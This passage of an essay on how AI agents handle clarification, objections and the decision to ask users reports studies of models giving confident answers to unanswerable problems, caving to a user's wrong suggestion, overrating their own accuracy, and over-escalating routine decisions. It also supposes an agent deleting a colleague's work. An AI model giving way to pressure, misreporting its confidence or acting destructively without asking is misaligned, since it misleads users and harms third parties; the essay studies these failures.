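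The story is invented, but Abbaschian also cites a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. If that holds for users of today's agents, an agent can't rely on the other person to catch its mistakes as much as a human colleague can.

### How specific people are

Listeners can signal trouble more or less precisely, from "Huh?" to "Who?" to "You mean" followed by a guess. Schegloff and colleagues found that people favour the more precise forms, and sometimes drop a vague one halfway through. One speaker, told that a visitor is staying "til uh Monday", begins "Til-", breaks off, and asks whether that means a week from tomorrow. When one attempt fails, the next tends to be more precise. A speaker trying to find out where someone's cousin teaches asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

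Those examples are all in English. To see whether other languages work the same way, *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared video recordings of conversations between families and friends in twelve languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from five continents. In 48.5 hours of recordings, listeners started a repair 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

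The same three forms appeared in every language studied and made up about 92 per cent of cases. An open request, like "Huh?", doesn't identify the problem. A restricted request, like "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, like "She had a boy?", gives the listener's understanding for the speaker to confirm or correct.

People in all twelve languages tended to choose the most specific form of request they could, and used open requests mainly when they had little information. The estimated chance that a repair would start with an open request was 39 per cent in ordinary conditions, 78 per cent if there had been noise, and 76 per cent if the listener had been busy with something else. It was 9 per cent when the trouble was in an answer, where the listener has some idea of what is coming.

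The choice also affects who does the work. "Huh?" is one syllable and usually makes the other person repeat the whole turn, whereas a good guess takes more effort but needs only a "yeah" in return. Dingemanse and colleagues measured the length of what each person said and found that the listener's share of the work rose with each step towards a specific guess. On average, the question and the fix together were about as long as the turn that had caused the trouble. The researchers see the listener's extra effort as a kind of altruism, since a selfish listener would say "Huh?" every time.

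The mix of repair forms seems to depend on the activity, so friends chatting over a meal may use a different mix from people doing a job together. *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of recordings. In one, pairs of Dutch speakers took turns directing each other in a face-to-face object-matching task. They started 378 repairs in eight hours, and 83 per cent were candidate understandings. In the other, French speakers played an expert and a novice discussing a topic over a video link. They started only 47 repairs in seven hours, of which 15 per cent were candidate understandings and nearly half were open requests. The two sets differ in language, medium and activity, so it is impossible to say which made the difference. The matching task is closer to an agent's situation, because the pairs had to settle exactly which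 object was meant before they could go on.

### Three ways to ask about the test accounts

Nadia's agent could use any of the three forms. Suppose it first searches the database for names containing "test" and finds 41 accounts created before 2025.

| The agent's question | What Nadia has to do | What the question can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you clarify what you'd like me to delete?" | Work out what was unclear and write the request again | Anything she happens to think of, including that she meant the practice copy of the database | Whatever she leaves out again |
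| "How old does an account have to be?" | Supply a date | A wrong cut-off | A wrong idea of what a test account is, or of which database she meant |
| "Do you mean the 41 accounts in the live database with 'test' in the name and a creation date before 2025?" | Read the question, then say yes or correct it | A mistake in any detail it spells out | Test accounts with ordinary names, and real customers with "test" in theirs |

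The open question is usually the worst of the three, although it looks modest and thorough. It doesn't tell Nadia which word caused the trouble, so she may well type the same sentence again, as people usually do in speech when they hear "Huh?" An agent also has less reason than a person to ask it, because it doesn't miss words through noise or distraction. The open form still makes sense if her message breaks off halfway, or if the agent has looked for the answer and has no reasonable guess.

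The restricted question suits a fact that only Nadia knows. If "old" to her means anything from before the shop changed its payment system, the agent can't find that out by searching. She can type a date quickly, and the agent hasn't influenced her answer by suggesting one. But the question doesn't check the agent's other assumptions, so she may answer "two years" and never learn that the agent is about to work on the live database.

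The candidate understanding requires the least from her if it is right, and it shows her several of the agent's assumptions. Including the number also helps, because if she expected about a dozen accounts, she will stop when she sees 41. The agent has to search the database before it can write such a question, but this takes it little effort compared with what a colleague would need for the same work.

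The table's last question could still go badly wrong. One of the 41 "test" accounts might belong to a customer called Mrs Testa, and Nadia wouldn't see this because the question gives her only a rule and a total to confirm. A yes-or-no question also makes "yes" the easy answer, which favors the agent's guess over whatever she would have said unprompted.

People seem quite willing to reject a guess they know is wrong. In the 1977 recordings, most of the blunt corrections come just after someone has offered a guess, because a guess invites the other person to accept or reject it. When Bill says, "Quail, I think," Ben pauses for a second and a half and says, "No that's not quail, that's a pigeon." The greater risk is that Nadia doesn't know the guess is wrong, because she hasn't looked at the list. The agent should therefore check the list for oddities itself and put the doubtful names in the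 question.

The length of a candidate understanding also matters. Those that Dingemanse and colleagues collected averaged 13 characters. Their measure of effort counts what people say, not what they have to read or think about. That omission hardly matters for "She had a boy?", but it matters a good deal for an agent that can produce a page of assumptions in a few seconds, because a user who has to study a page before saying "yes" is again doing most of the work.

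A very short form can fail too. People often repeat just the troublesome word, as Nancy did with "Eleven?", but the other person may only confirm it. When a caller asks a radio host "As a teacher?", the host says "Yes." If the agent asks "Old?", Nadia may reply "Yes, old" without explaining what she means.

### How people refuse

When the agent understands a request but thinks it is a bad idea, it has to give a dispreferred response. People have an elaborate way of doing that.

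Kendrick and Torreira illustrate this with two invitations from one telephone call. Rose asks Bea, "Why don't you come and see me sometimes", and Bea starts saying "I would like to" before Rose has finished. When Rose invites her over for coffee that same morning, Bea hesitates and says, "Well that's awfully sweet of you", then "I don't think I can make it this morning". She explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

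Kendrick and Torreira counted hesitant openings in 195 responses to invitations, offers, requests and suggestions. An in-breath, an "uhm" or a "well" opened 65 per cent of the refusals but only 24 per cent of the acceptances. A response that began with "well" had a 78 per cent chance of being a refusal, compared with 21 per cent for a response with none of these openings.

People who know these habits can anticipate a refusal. In an example that the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz published in 1984, and that Kendrick and Torreira reprint, one speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker adds, "Nothing special?", and the other person can now agree by saying "No."

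People can refuse without saying "no". When Emma invites Nancy to come down and visit, Nancy says, "You're a real sweetheart." When Mark suggests that Joanne call him on Saturday morning, she says that she'll probably call him on Thursday. Kendrick and Torreira count both replies as refusals because an acceptance was due and neither woman gave one.

Softened refusals are therefore easy to miss. An assistant with no training in conversation analysis classified a fifth of the responses using the authors' written criteria, and agreed with them on 87 per cent. The assistant disagreed on the rest despite having transcripts to study and looking for refusals, advantages that a user skimming an agent's message between meetings lacks.

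### What an agent should copy

The most useful part of Bea's refusal is the reason. If she had only said no, Rose wouldn't have known whether to suggest another day. An agent that says why it objects likewise gives the user something to act on. Nadia might know that the reason is out of date, or be able to remove the obstacle.

How long a model takes to answer depends on how busy the servers are and how much reasoning it does, so users can't read a pause as a sign of an objection, as they might with a person. The agent has to put the whole objection into words.

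An agent should put its objection at the top of a written report, because the user may not read to the end. Rose had to listen to all of Bea's turn, which took a few seconds, but a report can run to several paragraphs. If it opens with the work that went well and mentions near the end that the agent left out part of the job, the user may miss the omission.

Mild wording can be ambiguous when an agent uses it. Bea says "I don't think" to be polite, since she knows she has to stay at home, but agents need the same words to report real uncertainty. If Nadia's agent writes "I think some of these accounts may still be in use", she can't tell whether it has checked and is being polite or is guessing. The agent would do better to hedge only what it doesn't know: "Three of these accounts logged in last night. I don't know what uses them."

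People also object by asking a question. Schegloff and colleagues note that speakers regularly use repair questions, and hear them, as a sign of disagreement to come. Someone who asks "You're driving home?" after a friend's third glass of wine has heard the plan and is objecting to it. The friend can then change the plan without anyone having to disagree. An agent that asks "Are you sure you want to delete these accounts?" is trying to object in the same way, but the question gives Nadia no reason to doubt her decision. She'll probably say yes, because computers have asked her that question many times before.

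The same habit may lead Nadia to hear criticism when the agent asks "The live database?" only because it doesn't know. Briefly explaining why it is asking would prevent that: "There's also a practice copy, so do you mean the live database?"

A defender of the softer form could say that it spares the other person's feelings and keeps the matter open. A flat refusal from an agent can seem final, and a user may drop a good plan because the agent objected firmly to something it had misunderstood. Users may also tire of an agent that sounds like an inspector.

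But people can vary how they refuse without changing the refusal. An agent can say clearly what it has or hasn't done and still be courteous about the rest. Nadia's agent might write: "I haven't deleted anything yet. Three of the 41 accounts logged in last night, so something may still depend on them. Should I delete the other 38?" This is an inference from telephone calls between people and would need testing on people who use agents.

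### When the user questions the model

Trouble can also lie in what the model says, and then the user has to signal it. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how models handle both cases in four-turn conversations.

They used 2,511 mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. One of the unanswerable ones has Faye putting pencils and crayons into 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and asks how many crayons Faye has. Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96. The user's problem was the first turn and the model's answer the second. In the third turn the user questioned the answer in one of three ways, which correspond roughly to the three forms of repair:

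- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that" the model's answer "is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The model answered again in the fourth turn. The number 36 was used every time and was not the right answer to any of the solvable problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues ran every problem on five models and collected 25,555 first answers and 76,665 second answers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral 7B, all old or small by late-2026 standards.

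| Model | Solvable problems answered correctly at first (%) | Unsolvable problems recognised at first (%) | Correct answers to solvable problems kept after the user's question (%) | How much more often "36" came up on unsolvable problems when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 41 | 99 | Hardly at all |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 42 | 98 | About 200 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 95 | 18 | 57 to 69 | About 54 times |
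| Phi-4 | 97 | 45 | 97 to 100 | About 17 times |
| Mistral 7B | 85 | 40 | 63 to 92 | About 44 times |

In the second turn, every model gave a definite answer to more than half of the unanswerable problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues think that training that rewards helpfulness and compliance is a plausible cause. Even a pass doesn't show that a model asked the user for the missing information, because saying that the problem had no answer was enough to pass.

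The share of wrong answers that mentioned a difficulty ranged from 42 per cent for Phi-4 to 70 per cent for Claude. These figures are rough because the simple classifier behind them was right only about three-quarters of the time. A warning inside a confident answer is a weak repair because, like an objection in the last paragraph of a report, it leaves the user to notice the problem.

The models differed most after the user's question. GPT-4o kept nearly all its correct answers but also more than 70 per cent of its wrong ones, and how the user asked made little difference. Phi-4 behaved much the same, keeping at least 75 per cent of its wrong answers, but when the user suggested 36, it abandoned 23 per cent of its correct judgements that a problem had no answer.

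DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite fault. It corrected between 62 and 70 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but also abandoned between 31 and 43 per cent of its right ones. The question seems to have prompted it to change its answer, whatever the answer was.

Mistral's responses depended heavily on how the follow-up question was worded. When asked whether its specific answer was correct, it kept 92 per cent of its right answers to solvable problems and corrected 62 per cent of its wrong ones. When asked just "Are you sure?", it kept only 64 per cent of the right ones. When asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", it replaced 79 per cent of its wrong answers with new wrong answers.

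Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the solvable problems well, but the user could easily sway it on the unsolvable ones. When the user asked if it was sure of a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem, it recognised its mistake between 34 and 46 per cent of the time. When the user suggested 36 instead, that rate fell to 13 per cent. It gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems.

Claude has some reason to take the user's suggestion of 36 seriously, because when a problem leaves out a number, a user who suggests an answer may know what the number was. But Claude should say what would have to be true for 36 to be right instead of just adopting it.

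The experiment has clear limits as evidence about agents. It covers only school-style mathematics, the models had no tools, and the instruction to mark a final answer in a box may have nudged them towards giving a number. The user's question also carried no information apart from a misleading suggestion, whereas in real use people tend to ask "Are you sure?" because they have noticed something.

Still, both kinds of failure would matter in Nadia's case. Suppose the agent proposes its list and she asks, "Are you sure those are all test accounts?" A stubborn agent says yes and deletes Mrs Testa's account. One that yields too easily apologises and produces a different list that may be no better. The agent should check the database again, which the models in the experiment could not do.

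How far the agent should give way depends on who knows better, as it did with Ruth's branches. If Nadia says, "By old I meant before 2023", the agent should accept that, because she knows what she meant. If she says, "Shouldn't there be 36 of them?", the agent can check by counting. It should tell her that there are 41 and show her the list, since the extra five may be the problem she sensed.

### Signals that models miss

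To respond well to a user's doubt, a model first has to recognise it. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this as observers. Trained people marked the repairs in the French expert-and-novice recordings, with considerable agreement. The researchers then gave models the same task on both the French and the Dutch material, with instructions to reason step by step.

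The models' labels matched the human ones poorly, and the models were worst at recognising that someone was signalling trouble at all. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that the models relied on particular words and neglected what was happening in the conversation. The explanations sounded reasonable but were misleading, so a developer who checked only the stated reasoning might have missed the problem.

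Labelling other people's talk is a different task from taking part in a conversation, and typed messages may be more explicit than speech. In the recordings, people also signal trouble without words. A furrowed brow tends to mark trouble in understanding, and raised eyebrows may mark trouble in hearing. In their study of visual features, Ngo and colleagues found that a detection program did better on both sets of recordings when it had information about faces and bodies as well as words and sound. An agent that receives only text lacks these cues and has to infer more from the words.

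The user may say very little. Suppose the agent writes, "I'll delete the 41 test accounts now," and Nadia types "41?" Because her reply comes just after an announcement, she is more likely to be doing what Nancy did when she said "Eleven?" than just asking the agent to confirm the number. The agent should hold off on the deletion and show her the accounts.

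## The view that an agent should ask only when the answer is worth the cost

Even a well-worded question can waste the user's time. A rival to the conversational view needs no theory of conversation. It holds that an agent should stop and ask only when acting on its best guess would, on average, be worse than taking the user's time with a question.

Suppose Marta, who runs a small theatre, writes to an agent: "Friday's show now starts at 7:30. Fix the website and email everyone with tickets." The theatre has a show this Friday and another next Friday. The agent estimates a 95 per cent chance that she means this week's.

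### The rule, with numbers

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule in a simple form. Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_l the cost of the human labour that a question takes up. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Asking costs c_l every time. The agent should therefore ask, or "escalate", if

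(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

Rearranging this shows that the agent should ask whenever p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. This threshold depends only on the ratio of c_l to c_w. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 75 per cent sure.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of Marta's time. If the agent changes the wrong date on the website, she needs ten minutes to fix it. If it emails the wrong audience, she spends five hours on the phone with people who have the wrong time.

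| | Changing the website | Sending the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | 10 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Average cost of acting at 95 per cent confidence | 0.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Confidence above which the agent should act | 80 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

The agent should change the website straight away but ask before it emails anyone. Both actions rest on the same guess about a word, and the turn-taking rules treat them alike. They differ in how much harm a wrong guess would do, and Ruth's agent needed to weigh that difference when it reached Owen's branch.

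The rule gives an odder result when the user is hard to reach. If Marta is running a dress rehearsal, stopping her might take twenty minutes of the cast's time instead of two. Twenty is more than fifteen, so under the rule the agent should send the emails without asking. Most people would rather it waited for the rehearsal to end. The formula leaves out this option because it compares only acting now with asking now, but waiting may do almost no harm if the show is days away.

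### From a calendar helper to language models

The idea is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. When someone opened a message, LookOut, which had been trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that they would want to put something in their calendar. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment.

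Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. Acting is best if the user wants the service and worst if they don't. Asking is a compromise, since it slightly delays people who want the service and mildly annoys people who don't. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works.

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
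|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the service, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.3p + 1.0(1 − p), and asking has 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.375. Asking and acting are equal when p is about 0.71. So the program should do nothing when p is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and about 0.71, and act when it is higher.

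The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then require a higher probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz also studied how long people read a message before they opened the calendar, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

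When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar to the right week instead of guessing the day. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. Marta's agent could likewise write the email and leave it in her drafts folder.

Later researchers studied more closely how interruptions disrupt people's work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, who showed that an interruption's effect depends on when it comes, and a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues, who measured what it takes to recover from a badly timed one. The paper finds the origins of the decision to ask in work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it had the information first.

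Using the value of information avoids the simple rule's assumption that asking always leads to the right action. An agent may have no idea whether Marta prefers trains or buses, but if only a bus runs, her answer has no value because it can't change the booking. The agent should ask about things that would change what it does, which are not always the things it is least sure of.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For each question it could ask, it predicts the user's answers under each meaning and estimates how good its best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the question and the answer, and asks only if the result is better than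 acting immediately.

In household tasks where a simulated user had unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of those preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering task, where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first.

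That last result fits conversation, where Annie could immediately correct Zebrach's wrong guess. Unlike REVOIR, ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt well to whether a question would help, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar method with fixed confidence thresholds in four settings: the game Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned threshold in each setting and needed no such tuning itself.

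### Does the model know how likely it is to be right?

The rule requires a calibrated estimate of p, meaning that about 95 per cent of the choices an agent is 95 per cent sure about should turn out right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount, so an agent that overrates itself by five points behaves as if the threshold were five points lower.

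This bias hardly matters for Marta's website, because the agent is well above the threshold anyway. For the emails, it lowers the threshold from 99.3 to 94.3 per cent. The agent's actual chance of being right is 95 per cent, so it now sends them, losing an average of fifteen minutes instead of two. When a mistake would be very serious, the threshold is close to 100 per cent, so even a small overestimate can change the decision. Estimates this high are also hard to check, because a developer would need to know how about a thousand similar decisions turned out to tell whether an agent is right 99 or 99.5 per cent of the time.

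DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted decisions and events from existing records: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model first made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then received its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a person.

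In most trials the model also received a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. By varying the hint, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. This threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the even smaller GPT-5-nano. The estimate was above 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so by this measure they would escalate more than half the time even when they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

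These trials had no specified costs, so no threshold for asking was wrong in itself. In practice, however, a developer who swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often the agent asks.

The researchers then removed the hint and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 per cent. GPT-5-mini's averaged 80 per cent, close to its real accuracy of 78 per cent, but was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. This measure is indirect, because a model may escalate rarely for reasons other than confidence.

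They also tried to improve the decisions of two models. In these trials the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for escalating, so the right threshold for acting was a 75 per cent chance of being correct. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Also told the costs | 63.9 | 75.8 |
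| Also allowed more reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Giving Qwen the costs had almost no effect unless it could also reason about them. When it reasoned without being given the costs, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and gained nothing overall.

Training worked best. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. But when they removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its score fell to about 84 per cent overall and to between 48 and 68 per cent at the cost ratio of four. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy, which it would need to do in real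 work, where nobody supplies the hint.

The study also covers only two-way predictions with known costs, and models that were small or already ageing by late 2026. Larger models may estimate their accuracy better, but the study gives no reason to expect size alone to fix the problem.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In that paper, a weaker model hands a problem to a stronger one, not to a person, and may do so partway through its answer. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss from bad decisions, which depends on the error in the model's estimate of its own success. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. When 30 per cent of the simulated failures looked just like successes, accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent, and the weaker model asked for help less often, although it needed help just as much. A small test on 257 programming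 tasks supported part of the theory but didn't include the full stopping rule.

### Whether questions improve the work

Asking also has to improve the result. The strongest evidence that it can do so comes from software development. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before starting work, but then had to finish alone. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

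| Model | No questions (%) | Questions first (%) | Full requirements from the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

These effects are very large, but the experiment's design favours asking. The tests run the software in a particular way, with particular inputs and outputs, and the client often had to supply those details. An agent that couldn't ask might write a sensible program and still fail. There was also no penalty for asking, so the experiment measures the benefit of questions but not the burden they would place on a busy client.

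The remaining gap reflects how much the agents failed to find out or use. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models that could ask questions, completed 67 per cent of the tasks. The agents got some requirements wrong even after the client had fully explained them. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69 per cent of the requirements that came up after the first request did so in the first quarter of the exchange, which is some support for asking early.

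A second experiment found much less benefit. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) used 189 tasks in which a model writes a formal specification in Lean, a language that a computer can check. A formal specification states exactly what a program may assume and what it must deliver. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked up to three or up to ten questions of a simulated developer who had the correct specification. It then wrote a fuller description of the task for the model that would write the Lean specification.

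| Model writing the specification | No questions (% correct) | Up to 3 questions (%) | Up to 10 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |

The eight changes range from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 6.3, and none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The larger allowance never improved the total, although the agent used about seven questions on average instead of fewer than three. The biggest losses were in the part of the specification that describes the program's output. Allaham and colleagues think the second model lost some of the information gained from the questions when translating it into Lean. If so, an agent can ask a good question, get a correct answer and still do no better because it can't use the answer.

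The two experiments may have had different results because the Upwork requests left out more information. The Upwork agents could hardly succeed without it, whereas the models writing specifications got about 60 per cent right from the original description.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information matters most. They had a model rewrite reports of software faults with some details left out. Across 700 such cases, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 per cent with the full reports to 23.7 per cent with the incomplete ones. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to fix the fault. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

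They also found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the simulated user could answer a smaller share of them. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to favour useful questions that a user could answer. On 250 incomplete reports, they compared it with other ways of asking.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
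| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

The gap between CLARITI and GPT-5 is only three tasks, so it is no evidence that CLARITI's questions led to better work. It is more impressive that CLARITI asked two fewer questions per task. When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4 per cent, barely better than without asking any questions. For one report, GPT-5 asked only about things the user couldn't have known, while CLARITI asked nothing.

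### What questions do to the user

The simulated users in these experiments never got tired, misread a question or had anything else to do. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how questions affect people. They gave 180 participants everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering and answered the other half immediately.

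Each participant worked through three decisions, each with a list of firm requirements. In two of the three, the assistant's answer broke one of the requirements. In the lock example, a participant might say they would rather install the lock themselves. The assistant would then recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the instructions set a one-week deadline. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the list, which stayed on the screen.

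| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups trusted the assistant or how often they opened its sources. Participants named the planted mistake in 30 per cent of the faulty answers when they had been asked questions and 38 per cent when they hadn't, but that difference wasn't significant either.

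Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60 per cent accepted an answer with a mistake in a part of the decision they had discussed, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues draw on Clark and Brennan's work on grounding to suggest that an exchange that establishes understanding of one detail may leave people feeling that the whole matter is settled.

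The experiment can't show that the questions alone caused this, because answers that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better, which is a good reason to accept them more readily. Participants also didn't have to use the lock they chose.

Still, it points to a drawback of asking that c_l leaves out. After telling the agent which Friday she meant, Marta may not notice that its email gives the time as 7:00. If one answer in ten contained a serious mistake, a 13-point rise in the acceptance of faulty answers would let through about 1.3 more mistakes per hundred answers. Whether that outweighs the benefit of asking depends on how many mistakes the questions prevent. The researchers suggest that a system should check the parts it asked about more carefully, since the user may check them less.

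### Where the two views disagree

An actor writes to the theatre to ask for a free ticket for his mother. The agent, which handles the inbox, is 90 per cent sure that Marta would agree, and a wrong guess would be about as bad for her as losing ten minutes' work. Acting without asking therefore loses her the equivalent of one minute on average, while a question takes two, so on this view the agent should send the ticket. On the conversational view it should ask, because giving away the ticket is Marta's decision.

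She might object even if the agent guessed right. "I'd have said yes, but you should have asked me" is a perfectly ordinary complaint, and the rule has no room for it, since a correct action costs nothing by definition. A defender could add a cost for being left out of a decision. If c_o is that cost, and the user bears it whether or not the agent guesses correctly, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × c_w + c_o > c_l

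This repairs the rule with an idea from the conversational view, since nobody can put a value on c_o without knowing whose decision it is. The cost view does suggest a way to ask less often, though. The agent could ask once whether it may give tickets to the cast's families, and apply the answer to every later request.

The opposite case is a high-stakes decision that the user has no special right or ability to make. The theatre is moving its bookings to a new system, and the agent must choose between two ways of converting the seat records. It is 90 per cent sure of one of them. A mistake would double-book a season and take up ten hours of Marta's time. The average loss from acting without asking is 60 minutes, so under the simple rule the agent should ask her. But Marta knows nothing about seat records and would only say "whatever you think".

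Someone who reasons from the value of information would agree with the conversational view here. Marta's answer wouldn't improve the choice, so asking her is no use, however much is at stake. The agent should try both methods on a copy of the records, or ask whoever built the system. CLARITI's results support this, since questions that users couldn't answer brought almost no benefit.

The loss from a mistake also depends on who is counted, and the formula counts only the person who delegated the task. If Ruth's agent deletes two weeks of Owen's work, the loss may be small for Ruth and large for Owen. A developer can decide to count both, but the reason for doing so has to come from outside the formula.

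In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) treat human judgement in software development as a scarce resource, to be allocated along with computing power and the agents' abilities. But they also hold that humans must keep authority over high-stakes judgements, so saving time cannot justify handing those judgements to an agent.

They also raise a difficulty for both views. People often don't know what they want until they see it. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one out. If the agent had asked beforehand, the manager might have confidently given an answer they later regretted. When an action can be undone, showing the user a result may therefore be more useful than asking a question.

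### Norms as a substitute for the calculation

A defender of conversational norms can accept that consequences are what ultimately matter but doubt that an agent should calculate them. An agent can follow a rule such as "Ask before you delete something that another person made" without a value for p, so it doesn't need to know how reliable its own guesses are. Such a rule may have grown out of long experience of which mistakes do serious harm.

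Horvitz let designers or users set LookOut's thresholds directly, without stating any utilities, although any threshold they chose would imply some view of the costs. His paper also lists socially appropriate behaviour among its principles, and compares the program to a courteous butler who notices when people are too busy to reply.

The case for a fixed norm is strongest when a mistake is very harmful. If a mistake is fifty times as bad as a question, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 98 per cent sure, and an agent that can't reliably tell 95 from 99 per cent may as well always ask. When the fine-tuned Qwen model had no hint to read, it made up a figure for its accuracy. It still decided correctly when the penalties for a mistake and a question were very far apart, because almost any plausible figure led to the same choice. Norms are also easier for users to predict.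 Marta can learn that the agent always checks before it emails the public, but she can't see a probability change from day to day.

A norm that doesn't weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of a question will sometimes produce pointless questions, such as whether to delete a colleague's empty test file, and users may stop reading them. A developer could reduce the problem by using norms for the few kinds of action that can do serious harm and are hard to undo, and estimates for the rest. The agent would then still rely on calculation when a mistake is only a few times as bad as a question. Its estimate of p determines whether it asks in those cases, which are also where the fine-tuned model did worst.

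## The view that delegated work is not a conversation

People often delegate a job so that they can do something else, but the conversational view and the cost view both assume that somebody will answer when an agent asks. Another view therefore treats delegation as work rather than conversation. Under this view, the agent should keep going until it has finished, settle doubts itself where it can, and report what it decided.

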